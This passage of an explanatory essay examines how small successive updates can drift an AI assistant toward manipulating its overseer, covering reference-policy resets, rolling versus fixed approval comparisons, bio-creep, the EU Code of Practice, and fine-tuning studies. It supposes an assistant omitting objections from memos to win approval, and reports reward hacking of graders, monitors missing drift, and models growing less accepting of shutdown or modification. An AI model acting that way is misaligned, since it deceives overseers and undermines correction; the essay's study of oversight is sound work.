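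The other method, which *GEPA* (2025) introduced, keeps a pool of prompts. It picks one as the parent, tries it on a small batch of tasks, and has a model rewrite it based on the results. The new prompt goes on to full evaluation only if it beats its parent on the same batch, a test that *AdaGEPA* (2026) calls a "strict local gate". Because the pool also contains older prompts, the search can go back to one and branch off in another direction. At the end, it still returns the prompt with the highest average score.

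Selection alone can make small steps add up in one direction. Suppose an automatic editor proposes random changes to the assistant's instructions, half of which would move it up one policy and half down one. If the developer keeps every change, the assistant will typically be about 14 policies from where it started after 200 proposals. If he keeps only the changes that raise approval, which are the upward ones, about 100 will pass, enough to take the assistant from policy 0 to policy 100.

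A realistic search would be slower because a gain of 0.2 percentage points is hard to detect in a batch of 100 memos, where chance alone shifts the approval rate by about five points. The search would accept many changes almost at random, and it would favor larger changes because they are easier to detect. A small edit to the instructions, like a small change to the weights, can also have a large effect. For example, adding "do not discuss objections" to a long set of instructions could take the assistant from policy 0 to policy 100 in one step.

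### Resetting the reference policy

Developers can try to limit cumulative drift by subtracting a penalty from the score for moving away from a chosen *reference policy*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training, but it can also be a later checkpoint. If $R(y)$ is the score of an output and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

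$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result of optimization as the reference policy tilted towards high-reward responses. The tilt has a definite size, so if the reference stays fixed, training past a certain point brings no gain.

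Suppose the original assistant sends a one-sided memo 1 percent of the time and a complete memo otherwise. Suppose also that the one-sided memo scores one point more and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of a one-sided memo by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so its share rises to 7 percent and stays there however long training continues.

If the developer then makes the resulting policy the new reference and trains again, the odds of a one-sided memo grow by another factor of 7.4. Repeating this raises the share of one-sided memos from 7 percent to 36, 80 and 97 percent, and past 99 percent in the fifth round, even though the penalty is equally strong in every round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that $k$ rounds with penalty strength $\beta$ have the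 same optimum as one round with strength $\beta/k$, provided each round reaches its optimum. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on where training ends if the reference is reset enough times.

Resetting the reference model is a standard technique for training reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that resets help because the penalty can come to dominate the score as training goes on, shrinking the updates. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes its reference periodically, which lets the reference keep up with progress while ruling out any single large drift, much as a sorites series contains no single large step.

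The reference can also move continuously, as in *EMA Policy Gradient*, where it is a moving average of recent weights. In a simplified model with a steady push from the score, the KL divergence between the policy and this average settles at a constant value while both keep moving. A developer who monitored only that divergence would see it level off, no matter how far the policy had moved from the original.

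Other developers use no such penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists several projects that obtained strong results without the penalty and two that reported substantial improvements with it. In another project, the penalty kept the model so close to its reference that its performance on a mathematics test stopped improving.

There is also evidence that resets can make a system better by its developers' own standards. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate scoring model as a stand-in for true quality. The smallest model in one family beat the human-written summaries 62 percent of the time with a fixed reference and 78 percent with resets. Two of the three other models also improved with resets, and the third stayed about the same. Weakening the fixed penalty didn't produce the same gain,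 even though the theoretical optimum is the same. On a second task the results were mixed, and the largest model did better with the fixed reference.

They attribute the gains to where each round of training ends. If training continues after the score has stopped rising, the policy tends to settle where small changes to it barely affect the score, and in their experiments the score was also more accurate there. So a reset lets a policy travel further, but not necessarily in a bad direction.

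### What a fixed penalty leaves free

A fixed KL penalty can prevent some serious failures. In another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a language model graded answers to math problems. The accuracy of one model they trained fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent without a penalty, but rose to 55.5 percent with the fixed penalty. One of their models learned to fool the grader with unnecessary brackets and formatting tags.

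But the penalty depends on how unusual an output is under the reference policy, not on whether it is manipulative. In the memo example, the rise from 1 percent to 7 percent one-sided memos is a divergence of only about 0.08 nats. Switching every memo to French would produce a far larger divergence if the original assistant almost always wrote in English. A fixed penalty also discourages removing any manipulation already present in the reference policy, because that counts as a departure too.

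The penalty makes an output impossible only if the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a related weakness when the reference is a model trained to imitate a trusted person. The penalty then excludes only what the imitator confidently predicts the person would never do. The paper proposes a "pessimistic" imitator that also excludes what the person *might* never do, though such a system may keep needing human help.

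How much a fixed penalty helps also depends on the errors in the score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where they are less rare. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies can reach arbitrarily high scores despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The best policy becomes more useful as the penalty is relaxed if the errors are light-tailed. The scoring models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

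### When to expect no drift toward manipulation

The argument for drift assumes that the score rises as the assistant becomes more manipulative, which isn't true of many scores. If a program tests the assistant's code or compares its answer with a known solution, the score doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so hiding objections doesn't raise it. The assistant may still learn to exploit other flaws in the score. Ackermann and colleagues, for instance, saw a model gain points for correct formatting at the expense of correct answers.

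Even approval can be a safe score if the overseer finds out what the memos omit. Suppose an auditor gives her the complete list of objections before she decides, and she approves fewer plans the more a memo left out. Policy 0 then has the highest score, and selection keeps the assistant there by rejecting every small step away. Approval might also peak partway, perhaps at policy 35, if memos with hardly any objections made her suspicious. A search that accepts only small improvements would then stop there too. The developer couldn't count on the peak coming that early, since it might just as well be at policy 90.

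A penalty for manipulation prevents drift if it outweighs the gain in approval at every step. Leaving out two more facts earns the assistant 0.2 points, so a penalty of 0.3 points for every two facts omitted would keep it at policy 0. If a detector flags only memos that omit more than 60 percent of the contrary evidence, selection could carry the assistant up to policy 60. The penalty must also stay accurate as the assistant changes. If the detector counts a fact as reported when it appears only in an appendix, the score will reward memos that move the objections there.

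A gradient update can reinforce only the kinds of memos that the assistant writes during training. If none of them leaves anything out, the overseer can't reward omission, even if an omission would have made her approve the plan more readily. Longer training weakens this protection, because a policy that leaves something out of one in 10,000 memos will do so about 100 times in a million.

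## Comparing each version only with the one before it

Even if optimization keeps pushing an assistant in one direction, the overseer has a chance to stop the drift whenever a new version comes up for approval. Whether she does depends partly on what she compares the new version with. In a *rolling comparison*, she judges each version only against the one before it. With a *fixed reference*, she judges every version against a single earlier one that she has assessed in full.

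Rolling comparison is a natural choice because people already use the current version, so the practical question is whether the new one would serve them worse. It is also well suited to catching sudden changes, like the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. But each version the overseer approves replaces the previous one as the standard for judging the next.

Suppose an assistant scores 95 out of 100 on a safety test, and its developer releases a new version only if it scores at most two points below the current one. A version that scores 93 passes. The next version is compared with 93, so a score of 91 passes too, and after ten approvals the score can be as low as 75. If the first version scores $s$ and the rule allows a loss of $d$ each time, the score can fall to $s - nd$ after $n$ approvals. If every new version were compared with the first instead, 93 would pass and 91 would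 fail.

A rolling comparison can be stricter than a fixed one. If the score first rises to 99, the next version needs at least 97 under the rolling rule but only 93 under the fixed one. The developer could avoid both weaknesses by requiring each version to score no more than two points below the best version so far, which would let the standard rise but not fall.

### Steps smaller than the measurement error

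A developer who kept the old test results would notice a fall from 95 to 75. Drift is harder to see when each step is smaller than the test's measurement error.

Suppose a test measures how one-sided the assistant's memos are, and repeated measurements of the same version vary with a standard deviation of 1. The true value rises by 0.2 with every release. To compare two versions, the overseer subtracts one noisy measurement from another, and the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The expected difference between neighbors, divided by its standard deviation, is

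$$z = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.14.$$

Researchers conventionally call a difference "significant" if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. A true step of 0.2 raises that chance only to about 5.2 percent. The overseer's test can therefore hardly distinguish this drift from no drift, and it is no better at the fiftieth release than at the first.

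The gap from the first version keeps growing. After $k$ releases the expected value of $z$ is $0.2k/\sqrt{2}$, which passes 1.96 at the fourteenth release. Because of the noise, the overseer then has only about an even chance of a significant result. Her chance reaches 80 percent at about the twentieth release.

She can detect the drift sooner if she tests the first version enough times to make its measurement error negligible. The difference between it and a later version then has a standard deviation of about 1, and the expected $z$ passes 1.96 at the tenth release. If she instead fits a straight line to the scores of all the versions, the expected $z$ also passes 1.96 at the tenth release. To reach an expected $z$ of 1.96 for a single step between neighboring versions, she would need to test both about 192 times as much.

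Finding no significant difference between consecutive versions is very weak evidence that they are alike. One remedy is to require the developer to prove that the new version is not much worse than the last. Drug regulators have long used tests of this kind, but these tests can also allow drift.

### Bio-creep

A *noninferiority trial* tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The analysis assumes that it is, and the manufacturer needs enough data to reject that assumption. But if each drug that passes becomes the comparison for the next, each can be slightly worse than the last. Statisticians call the resulting decline *bio-creep*. Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer doesn't prevent it, because the manufacturer only has to show that the new drug is not much worse than its predecessor.

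Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in software that learns from patient data. Their examples include a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers submit a procedure for making changes. Once the agency approved the procedure, they could release any update that passed it. The proposal contained no specific procedure, so Feng and colleagues compared several in simulations.

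Their simulated programs sorted patients into those with a condition and those without it. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients that a program correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. Write $m_1(f)$ and $m_2(f)$ for the sensitivity and specificity of version $f$. A new version $f'$ is acceptable relative to $f$ if

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - 0.05 \quad \text{for } k = 1 \text{ and } k = 2,$$

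and $f'$ is better than $f$ on at least one of the two. In words, it may lose up to five percentage points on one measure if it gains something on the other.

This relation isn't *transitive*, so a chain of acceptable updates can end in a version that is unacceptable relative to the first. Suppose the first version has 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. An update to 76 percent sensitivity and 81 percent specificity is acceptable, because specificity improves and sensitivity falls by only four points. A further update to 77 percent on both measures is acceptable relative to the second version, because sensitivity improves and specificity falls by four points. Yet this last version is worse than the first on both measures.

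Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- *Blind* approves every update.
- *Fixed* never approves one, so the first version stays in use.
- *Reset* tests each update against the version approved most recently.
- *Baseline* tests each update against the first version.
- *BAC*, short for "bad approval count", tests each update against every version approved so far.
- *BABR*, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", does the same but relaxes its limit on errors when the software demonstrably improves.

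Reset and Baseline limit the chance of error in a single test to 5 percent, but they don't limit how many errors build up over a long series. BAC, by contrast, keeps the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of 15 rounds to at most 0.2, where an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version. Each set of tests uses part of this allowance, which refills as old tests leave the window. BAC tests each update against the earlier versions, oldest first, and stops at the first failure.

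In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed steadily worse versions for 200 rounds. Each was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so two updates in a row lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, lasting 100 rounds, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the final approved version, averaged over 50 runs. The results for specificity were almost the same.

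| Policy | Steady decline | Rise, then alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | uninformative | 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Under steady decline, sensitivity fell by more than seven points with Reset, although its tests allowed a loss of only five. Reset approved about nine updates per run on average, while Baseline, BAC and BABR approved about one each. This kind of decline is called bio-creep, and comparing updates with the first version prevented most of it.

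Baseline did much worse when quality rose and fell. The first version was poor, so Baseline accepted almost any later one. It approved about 42 updates, many of which undid earlier improvements. Reset, BAC and BABR avoided this because their standards rose as the software improved. Reset did slightly better than the other two, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its requiring weaker evidence to approve an update. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations for the same reason that a developer would benefit from comparing safety scores with the best so far.

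The caution of BAC and Reset slowed progress in a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement. Average sensitivity over the run was 75.3 percent under BAC and 77.1 percent under Reset, compared with 79.0 percent under Blind, though all three ended at about 80 percent. Feng and colleagues also concede that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up many useful updates. They suggest that human experts might do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

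The parallel with manipulation is imperfect. A patient either has a blocked vessel or doesn't, so each prediction is right or wrong. An overseer could apply the same tests to the share of facts a memo omits, but she could not use them to determine how large a share makes the memo manipulative.

### When the population changes

BAC and BABR also assume that an update that performs better now will continue to do so. Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which the ranking of versions kept changing, as it might if the mix of patients changed. BAC then did worse than never updating at all, with an average sensitivity of 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for never updating.

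Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, took up this problem. A manufacturer can't know in advance how cautious an approval policy should be, because that depends on how fast the population changes and how good the proposals are. Her method uses a range of policies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have performed well. It can also *abstain*, in which case the software makes no prediction and incurs a fixed penalty.

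Abstaining makes an absolute guarantee possible. If $\delta$ is the loss assigned to abstaining and $\epsilon$ is a chosen margin, the expected average loss never exceeds $\delta + \epsilon$, provided the population changes by no more than a known amount from one period to the next. With losses between 0 and 1, an abstention loss of 0.10 and a margin of 0.05, the limit is 0.15. This limit isn't set relative to the previous version, so it doesn't loosen as versions accumulate. But because it applies only to the average, 15 rounds in a hundred could each have a loss of 1 if the other 85 had a loss of 0.

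For an assistant that writes memos, abstaining could mean that a person writes the memo instead, which would be easy enough to arrange. The method also needs a fresh sample of cases in every period, and labeling them correctly is harder. An auditor can count the facts a memo leaves out, but if the memo is a borderline case of manipulation, neither "manipulative" nor "not manipulative" is the correct label.

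### Counting changed outcomes

A simpler way to monitor updates is to count how often the new version does something different. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic of this kind for systems built on language models. If $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, declining to answer or referring the request to a person, the drift between consecutive versions is

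$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\right].$$

A developer would estimate the statistic by running both versions on a stored set of test requests. Abbas and colleagues propose it as a way to find the requests that somebody should inspect. They don't treat a change as a failure in itself, since the new outcome may be better.

Small differences between consecutive versions are a poor guide to the total change. Suppose the test set has 1,000 requests, the first version refers all of them to a person, and each release changes the outcome for 20 of them, so the statistic is always 2 percent. If each release answers a different 20 directly, the system refers nothing to a person after 50 releases. If the releases instead switch the same 20 requests back and forth, the system treats every request as the first version did after 50 releases.

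Adding up the differences between consecutive versions gives only an upper bound on the difference between the first version and the current one, as with total variation distance. With 50 values of 2 percent, the bound is 100 percent, so the actual difference could be any size. The developer already has the first version's outcomes for the same requests, so he can easily count how many differ under the current version and report that share next to the consecutive value. He should also run the same version twice, because language model outputs are partly random and some outcomes may differ even when nothing has changed.

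Abbas and colleagues point out that their statistic can't detect a change in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. In the memo example, every policy from 0 to 100 responds to a plan by sending a memo, so the statistic would be zero for every step, and zero for policy 0 compared with policy 100. Abbas and colleagues recommend a separate check of whether answers are correct, but even that could miss the drift, because everything in the one-sided memos is accurate. The developer would also have to measure what the memos omit.

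### The European Union's reference-model rule

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this. The European Commission's web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

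Every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must consider four risks, including harmful manipulation. This means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, particularly where people can't reasonably detect the influence. An AI system misleading its own overseer would count as harmful manipulation only if the overseer were a high-stakes decision-maker, though the Code also mentions deception as a possible cause of losing control of a model.

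Appendix 2 reduces a provider's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. For instance, the provider doesn't need to have independent external evaluators assess the model for the risk in question. A model can serve as the reference only if it either passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or was on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

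The rule blocks a chain of comparisons. Suppose model A has completed the full assessment, and model B qualifies as similarly safe, so the provider skips the outside evaluation of B. When model C is ready, the provider can't use B as the reference. It has to either compare C with A, which takes in all the change since A, or carry out a full assessment of C.

The text of the appendix suggests that B does not qualify as a reference, even if the provider completed everything required for it. If A loses its status as a reference and no other model can replace it, the provider has to complete the parts of "the full systemic risk assessment" that it skipped for B, so the assessment of B was not complete before. Samwald and colleagues also direct signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing risks, and a chain of partly assessed models would undermine that purpose.

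C can still become the reference for later models if the provider assesses it in full. But the provider then has to show that C's risks are acceptable by criteria it has set out in advance and with a safety margin, not just that C resembles A. For manipulation, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability. The provider chooses these levels and can revise them, so drift could return through a series of small revisions to the criteria. The Code makes such revisions easier to trace because the provider must log how and why it changed the criteria.

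The test for "similarly safe" is also vague. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference's, within a "negligible" margin of error, but the provider may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no "material increase" in risk. The tolerance principle now applies to "minor" instead of "manipulative". Suppose the reference scores 60 on a test of persuasive ability. If a score of 61 is a minor increase, it is hard to see why 62 wouldn't be, and the same reasoning applies to 63.

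This is still an improvement for the overseer. To let through a model with a score of 75, she would have to call a 15-point increase minor. Under a rolling comparison, she would only have to call a one-point increase minor, 15 times.

The benchmarks also mainly measure what a model can do. An assistant that learned to leave more facts out of its memos might score no higher on persuasion, because it already had the ability and has only become more inclined to use it. The Code covers such a change with a separate condition, which excludes models with known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. But a provider that doesn't measure omissions may not know about the change.

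The exception for older models is another weak point. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can be a reference without a full assessment, so a series of comparisons may start from a model that nobody examined for manipulation in the way the Code now requires. The most capable new models can hardly benefit from this exception, since they score well above models of that age. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes a more typical use of the rule. A developer that trains large, medium and small models together can demonstrate the safety of the largest and rely on that for the smaller ones if it gives them similar safeguards. Drift can't build up across these models because they aren't successive versions.

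The rule doesn't appear to have changed in 2026, as the European Commission's page still showed the July 2025 text that September. Enforcement did change. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

*Marginal-risk clauses* allow a related comparison, in which a provider counts only the risk that its model adds to what other available models already pose. If every provider relied on such a clause, each release could be slightly riskier than the last and still be acceptable, and the whole industry would be making a rolling comparison. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in a German trade magazine, reports that at a meeting with the signatories in July 2026, the AI Office took the position that providers may use these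 clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

### What a fixed reference can't do

A reference becomes outdated over time. If the overseer assessed the first version on plans for office purchases and the assistant now writes about hospital budgets, the old results may be a poor guide to the new memos. An outdated reference can also be too lenient, as Baseline was. Suppose the first assessed version was policy 20 and training has since improved the assistant to policy 0. A rule that allows anything no worse than the reference would allow the assistant to return to policy 20.

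Safety detectors can fail as well. Developers sometimes build a detector on a model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the model converts texts into, and keep using it after they update the model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of such updates on detectors of toxic comments. They trained each detector on the original embeddings, then tested it, without retraining, on slightly shifted embeddings of the test comments.

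A shift of size 0.02 reduced the detector's score from 85 percent to 50 percent. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. But its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to about 0.73, and it made 72 percent of its errors with high confidence. A developer who monitored confidence alone could easily have missed the failure.

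These shifts were artificial, and real updates may behave differently. The shifts may also have been larger than reported. Sahoo and colleagues describe a turn of about one degree, but their formula for random shifts adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates separately, which would turn the embedding by about 31 degrees. The experiment shows that a detector can fail without obvious signs, but it is poor evidence of how small an update can break one.

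To guard against this, a developer can check the detector against labeled memos from each new version. If he has to replace the detector, the reference checkpoint's old score is no longer comparable with the new ones, so he has to score the reference again with the new detector. He therefore needs to keep the reference checkpoint in working order, along with its test results.

A fixed reference also limits only how far the assistant can move from it, and doesn't show where manipulation begins. Suppose the rule lets the assistant move up to five policies above the reference. If the reference is policy 10, the assistant can reach policy 15, which is clearly acceptable. If it is policy 28, the assistant can reach policy 33, a borderline case. If it is policy 66, the assistant can reach policy 71, which is clearly manipulative. The limit is five policies in each case, so the rule's value depends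 on the full assessment of the reference and on the overseer's standards staying the same.

### When the result is a word

Under the Code, a provider may express the risk estimate from a full assessment as a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical". If a developer rates the risk from one model as "very low" and the risk from its successor as "low", that is a reason to ask what changed. The new rating suggests that the developer now sees more risk or is less sure that the risk is small.

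A verbal risk rating doesn't show how much the risk has changed. Suppose the developer uses "very low" for a chance of serious harm below 1 percent and "low" for a chance between 1 and 5 percent. A rise from 0.9 to 1.1 percent changes the rating, but a much larger rise from 1.1 to 4.9 percent doesn't. If the developer hasn't attached numbers to the words, there is no threshold to check the risk against, and a team that sees little difference from the previous model can keep repeating the old rating indefinitely.

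The change in rating could also have several causes. The new model may be more dangerous, the developer may have found better tests, or the report writers may have started to use the words differently. One way to tell these apart is to reassess the older model with the new tests and standard. If it is now also rated "low", the change in rating is not evidence that the newer model is riskier.

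## What has been measured in language models under repeated change

An ideal test of the sorites argument would take an AI system through a long series of small updates and measure, after each one, how much the system manipulates the person who approves the updates. None of the studies reported here does this. Most measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or gives otherwise safe answers, usually over a handful of large changes. The evidence closest to manipulation concerns how a chatbot treats its users, not its overseers. Still, the studies show that behavior can worsen steadily under repeated training, and that a change can be small by one measure but large by another.

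### One specialty after another

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a particular use. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned the small open model Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then programming, with 5,000 ordinary examples for each field. After each field, they computed a safety score out of 100 by averaging how often the model refused 200 harmful requests, how truthfully it answered a standard set of questions, and how free its answers were from social bias. In an extension, they added finance and science. The table gives averages over five runs.

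| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The order of the fields made little difference. Guo and colleagues tried all six orders of the first three, and ordinary fine-tuning always ended between 40.5 and 44.9.

SafeAnchor, a method for slowing the decline, uses 500 sample conversations to find the directions in which a change to the weights most affects safe behavior. It removes most of each training update's movement in those directions. After training in each field, it tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5 percent below the original model's, SafeAnchor gives the model extra safety training. The average score on the three specialties rose from 38.2 to 61.4,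 nearly as much as under ordinary fine-tuning, which raised it to 62.7.

The safety score still fell by about two points per field. If that rate continued, the protected model would take about 24 fields to lose what the unprotected one lost in three. The refusal test uses a fixed reference, but it doesn't cover truthfulness or bias, so those parts of the score can fall without triggering a repair. Another component penalizes changes in the model's answers to the 500 sample conversations, but compares each version only with the one before.

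These steps are too large to form a sorites series. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score by 13 to 18 points in each of the first three fields, and an overseer who tested neighboring versions could hardly have missed that. But each field involved about 940 training updates, so the average loss per update was less than 0.02 points. Guo and colleagues tested the model only at the start and end of each large step, and a sorites series may well lie in between.

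### Inside a single training run

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, studied what happens over the course of fine-tuning. They trained three open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat) on 5,000 harmless examples from either Dolly or Alpaca, two general collections of instructions and answers.

To tell whether the weights were moving somewhere dangerous, they first trained a copy of the model on unsafe examples. The difference between its weights and the original's gives a "danger direction" $V$. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ updates, the movement in that direction is

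$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle.$$

This quantity starts from $\theta_0$, so it tracks cumulative drift. The researchers constructed a "safety direction" in the same way from a copy with additional safety training. To check both directions, they moved the original weights along each one. The model became less safe along the first direction and safer along the safety direction.

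When Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, $p$ rose from 0 to about 6 while its safety score, which a separate scoring model assigned, fell only from about 5 to 4. After that the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped from 4 to below 1. Movement in the safety direction stayed close to zero throughout. The scores of Qwen3-8B and Llama-2 declined in these two phases on both Dolly and Alpaca. Llama-3.1's score followed the same pattern on Dolly but declined more evenly on Alpaca. More data led to more drift. Qwen3-8B's final score was 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after training on 50,000.

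The steady movement of the weights is good evidence of gradual drift. The late collapse shows that equal movements of the weights don't produce equal changes in behavior, so an overseer who extrapolated from the slow early decline would have greatly overestimated the later model's safety. But the collapse needn't contain any large steps. Ten passes through 5,000 examples in batches of eight make about 6,250 updates, and a steep fall spread over even a few hundred of them could consist of steps too small for any test to detect.

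The amount of training data is also a poor guide to the size of a step. Wang and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how strongly each pushed the weights towards danger and away from safety. Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 71 percent of a set of harmful questions after training on 1,000 of the highest-ranked Dolly examples, but to fewer than 3 percent after training on 1,000 of the lowest-ranked.

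### How small a change a test can detect

To catch small steps, a developer has to know the smallest step the test can detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats a behavioral test like a laboratory scale, which one checks by weighing the same object twice and weighing objects of known weight.

The first check is the *null test*. Each version of a model answers every question twice, and any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 combinations of model, training and settings. The two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

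Kaplan deliberately induced drift by fine-tuning copies of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions. He varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, which he called the "dose", and kept the rest correct. Copies of the same model differed only in dose, since all received the same questions and the same amount of training. He then asked each copy questions unrelated to medicine, mainly about whether it would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. An answer counted as *aligned* if the model declined. Drift is the difference between a copy's share of aligned answers and that of a copy trained only on correct medical answers.

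Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the drift that the test would find 80 percent of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this threshold was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, because their answers varied more.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. Kaplan calculates that detecting a drift of 5 points in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions. By the same rule, detecting a drift of one point would take 25 times as many, or roughly 1,250 to 3,500.

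An overall score can also hide a large change in one kind of behavior. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior together. After fully harmful training, the overall share of aligned answers fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share on self-interest fell by about 18 points. A general safety score could similarly hide an assistant's rising tendency to mislead its overseer.

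### Stable answers, moving internals

Qwen3.5-9B normally writes out some reasoning before it answers, but users can switch this off. Kaplan tested the same copies with reasoning on and off. He also took internal readings with a published method. It finds a direction in the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that separates power-seeking responses from others. The table gives each internal reading as a share of the shift in the copy with only harmful answers.

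| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift without reasoning (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the copy with 75 percent harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one with none. Even an overseer who used the harmless copy as a fixed reference for every comparison would have found nothing until the share of harmful answers reached 90 percent. She would then have seen what looked like a jump, although the internal readings and the answers without reasoning had been changing steadily. Whether a series is gradual can thus depend on how it is measured.

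A little reasoning was enough to produce this effect. In a separate experiment with the 75 percent copy, drift fell from 21 points without reasoning to 5 points with up to 256 tokens of reasoning, although the limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to reduce drift, but by less, and that result is uncertain.

Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned its way to bad conclusions and then concealed them, since fewer than 2 percent of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. He suggests that the medical examples, which contained no reasoning, may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to take effect again. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing models both with and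 without it.

The internal readings can also be misleading. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful answers moved it beyond that point, but did not make the model's answers more self-interested. An overseer who relied on the raw reading would have raised an alarm over harmless training. Readings also differed by up to about 20 percent of the full shift between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

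The results also warrant caution because both models are small and most doses were tested with only one training run. Readings from different servers varied by up to 3 points, as much as the smallest drift the test could detect with reasoning on.

Kaplan trained every copy from the same original model, rather than training the 50 percent copy further to obtain the 75 percent one. He therefore measured how behavior depends on the share of harmful data, which may differ from how it changes over successive updates.

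The behavior in Kaplan's main experiments that is closest to an overseer's concerns is whether the model would accept being stopped or modified. Without reasoning, the share of aligned answers on this fell by 10 percentage points at a dose of 75 percent and by 17 points at 100 percent. Openly refusing correction is a problem for the overseer, but it isn't manipulation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

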